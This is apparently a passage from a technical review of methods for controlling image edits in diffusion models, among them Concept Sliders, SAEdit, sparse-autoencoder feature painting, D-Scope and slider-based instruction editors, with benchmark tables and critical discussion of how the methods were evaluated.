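| Property | Prompt-to-Prompt, strength of change | LPIPS | Slider, strength of change | LPIPS |
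|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 0.15 | 5.59 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 | 0.25 | 7.60 | 0.09 |

Rust gives the fairest comparison because the two methods changed it by about the same amount, and the slider altered the rest of the picture much less. The age slider also changed a person's apparent race or gender in 10% of pictures, compared with 33% for Prompt-to-Prompt. Removing the race terms from training raised this rate to 36%. Training full-size weight changes instead of small LoRA matrices raised it from 10% to 19% and increased LPIPS from 0.06 to 0.23.

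Sliders can also improve image quality. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary SD-XL pictures that showed hands, but in 22% when the researchers used a slider trained to move from "poorly drawn hands" towards realistic ones.

These results are strong, but they provide little evidence that interpretability helps with control, because training finds the direction automatically and nobody has to know which components deal with age or hands.

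### Changing one person in the picture

A slider in the weights affects the whole picture, so an age slider would make both the woman and the man older. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, instead change the text vector *e* of a single word:

$$e_{\text{man}} \rightarrow e_{\text{man}} + \alpha\,\Delta e.$$

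This works because CLIP's text encoder gathers much of the information about a subject in the vector for its noun. The simplest way to find an age direction *Δe* is to subtract the vector for "person" in "a young person" from its vector in "an old person", and average the difference over many such pairs. Directions found this way often have side effects. For example, a direction for a vehicle's price sometimes turned the car to face the other way.

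Baumann and colleagues therefore also train *Δe* through the generator, using a target much like that of Concept Sliders but choosing the strength at random at each training step. These directions worked about as well as simple subtraction for increasing a property, and changed the picture less when decreasing one. Directions trained on SD-XL also worked in other generators that use the same text encoder.

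Even a direction applied to one word can change the background. When the researchers made a woman on a sofa older, her furniture and plants also changed, presumably because the generator has learned what older people's homes tend to look like. Starting the change a few steps late reduced this without adding running time. Adding Prompt-to-Prompt reduced it further but doubled the running time.

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) find editing directions with a 65,536-feature SAE. They train it on the output of the text encoder T5, which lets them use the same directions in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. To find a direction for laughing, they compare the features active in "a woman" and "a woman laughing", keep those that increase most in relative terms, and combine the results from 100 such pairs. They then add the direction to the features of one word and decode the result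 into a new text vector, without changing the generator.

The separation isn't perfect. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and a green dog looked like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the SAE can't fully separate ideas that the generator associates with each other.

### Painting with sparse features

An SAE inside the image network can show what each part contributes, and lets users switch on features at chosen places. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al., 2024) studies SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates an image in one to four steps.

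They first switched off each of the 11 blocks that take in the prompt and chose the four with the greatest effect. For each of these four, they recorded what the block added to the residual stream at 256 positions in 1.5 million pictures, then trained an SAE with 5,120 features on these recordings. To interpret a feature, they mapped where it is active and strengthened or removed it.

Three of the four blocks have fairly clear roles, while the fourth's role is unclear. Switching off the composition block changes the size, orientation and framing of objects. Its features often match phrases in the prompt. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, removing one feature took away the strings of lights and removing another took away the tents. The detail block adds small details such as buttons and collars, and the style block adds colour, texture and lighting. SD-XL users already knew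 the broad roles of the composition and style blocks, but SAEs divide each block into much finer controls.

To use a feature, the user paints a region *M* on the picture and chooses a strength α. The model then adds the feature's direction *f* to the block's output *D* at every position *i* in that region:

$$D_i \rightarrow D_i + \alpha M_i f.$$

For example, the researchers could add tiger fur to a pirate's face by using the feature for it. Features found in one-step generation also worked in four-step generation and in ordinary SD-XL without retraining. In SD-XL, the researchers had to add the feature when the model ran with the prompt and subtract it when the model ran with the empty prompt, because adding it in both cases cancelled much of the effect. An SAE trained on one layer of Flux gave similar examples.

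For a more systematic test, Surkov and colleagues generated 296 pairs of pictures in nine categories. Each pair, such as a bunny and a pig, started from the same noise, and the features that differed most between the two pictures were transferred from one to the other. At a given LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference between images, SAE features brought the picture closer to the desired result than either single neurons or plain steering, which transfers the whole activation. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved somewhere else. Plain steering was still highly effective, and transferring more SAE features produced almost the same result as steering. The SAE's main advantage is that it can transfer only part of the difference between two pictures.

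Most of the selected features came from the style block when the edit changed colour, material, background or style, and from the detail block when it changed objects. The composition block contributed few, perhaps because the paired pictures already had similar compositions.

### Finding one feature among thousands

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a suitable feature using only words, whereas the test on SDXL Turbo required a second picture that already had the desired property. For each feature, the method collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and averages their vectors from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. A query such as "red dress" then selects the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector.

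That query may select a feature for dresses instead of redness, so the researchers also tried subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before searching. This raised the average strength of the change for all 15 SAEs and all three generators in the main test.

The test covered 1,000 edits to colour, material, texture and similar properties. A segmenter outlined the object, and the method changed activations only inside the outline. The generators were all diffusion transformers. In the table, "strength" is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity inside the outline and "outside" is LPIPS in the rest of the picture, both multiplied by 1,000:

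| Method | SANA-Sprint, strength | Outside | Nitro-1-PixArt, strength | Outside | SANA, strength | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |
| Full activation difference | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| Best SAE, one feature | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | 54 | 30.0 | 242 |

Editing with a single feature had 78–86% of the effect of using the full activation difference, which requires generating the target picture first. It also changed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did, partly because of the outline.

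The reported edit strengths are probably optimistic. Xu and colleagues tried several settings for each edit and reported the one with the highest score, but an ordinary user couldn't pick the best setting so reliably. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, which could favour features that suit SigLIP 2 rather than people. They didn't test random features for comparison. In one example, doubling the setting from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't strengthen the edit but nearly doubled the change outside the outline.

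The researchers trained 150 SAEs. One of them explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations using only 1.5% of its features, which leaves few controls to choose from.

Sliders have also reached video generators. *FreeSliders* (2025) presents a version for images, audio and video that doesn't need training for each property.

### Models trained to edit

Some models are now trained to edit a picture according to an instruction, such as "make the man older". *SliderEdit++* (2026) names FLUX-Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.2, Nano Banana and GPT-Image as recent examples. These models work on any photo without first searching for its starting noise. Research on model internals contributed to this approach. Helbling and colleagues note that other researchers have used cross-attention maps to make synthetic training data for instruction editors.

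Kamenetsky and colleagues compared SAEdit directly with FLUX-Kontext. Participants saw each edit at three strengths and chose between the two methods. FLUX-Kontext has no built-in scale, so the researchers either varied how strongly it followed the instruction or had a language model write "light" and "extreme" versions. The table shows how often people preferred SAEdit, in per cent:

| Compared with | Preserving the picture | Following the prompt | Overall |
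|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Kontext, varied guidance | 73 | 71 | 70 |
| FLUX-Kontext, reworded instructions | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Concept Sliders on Flux | 71 | 67 | 71 |
| FluxSpace, which steers Flux's activations | 59 | 92 | 93 |

The study collected 390 responses. If these were spread evenly over the four comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the 60% to 40% lead on preservation is uncertain. The study also focused on pictures of people and tested gradual changes, which FLUX-Kontext wasn't built to make. The results support using SAEdit to adjust generated portraits smoothly, but they don't show that it is a better editor in general.

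Developers can also train an instruction-based image editor to let users adjust the strength of an edit on a continuous scale. *SliderEdit* (2025) does this for FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit with small LoRA matrices. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) fine-tunes an editor to accept a strength value along with the instruction. Its training data combine full-strength edits by FLUX-Kontext with intermediate images made by morphing between the original and the edited result. Neither method requires interpreting the model's features.

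These scales are still imperfect. *SliderEdit++* tested existing methods on a new benchmark and found that their changes were often far from continuous and that moving one slider could affect properties controlled by others. *FlowSlider* (2026) describes the most direct approach, multiplying the editing update by a chosen strength, as typically unstable. Smooth scales are therefore still worth pursuing, but they are no longer unique to methods based on interpretability.

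Painting a feature onto a region controls its location more exactly than a written instruction can. "Make the man older" is enough to pick out one person, but an irregular patch of tiger fur across half a face would be hard to describe. Older tools can regenerate a masked region, but Hertz and colleagues point out that this discards the region's original content, so it can't change only an object's texture.

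Internal features may be most useful for properties that nobody has named. Gandikota and colleagues took three neurons from StyleGAN, an older generator trained on faces, and used pictures made with them to train sliders for SD-XL. One neuron controls the cheekbones, another the width of the left side of the face, and the third the distance between the eyes. An SAE offers thousands of candidate controls, but the user has to browse them to find an unnamed property, because a text search like D-Scope's requires a name.

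An artist who has a visual change in mind can define it with before-and-after pictures instead. Gandikota and colleagues trained an eye-size slider this way that enlarged the average eye area to 2.75 times the original, with an LPIPS of only 0.06. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses very few examples to train a similar control, whose positive or negative strength switches the lights in a scene on or off. Outsiders can use trained sliders and SAE features with Flux, but not with hosted editors such as Nano Banana and GPT-Image.
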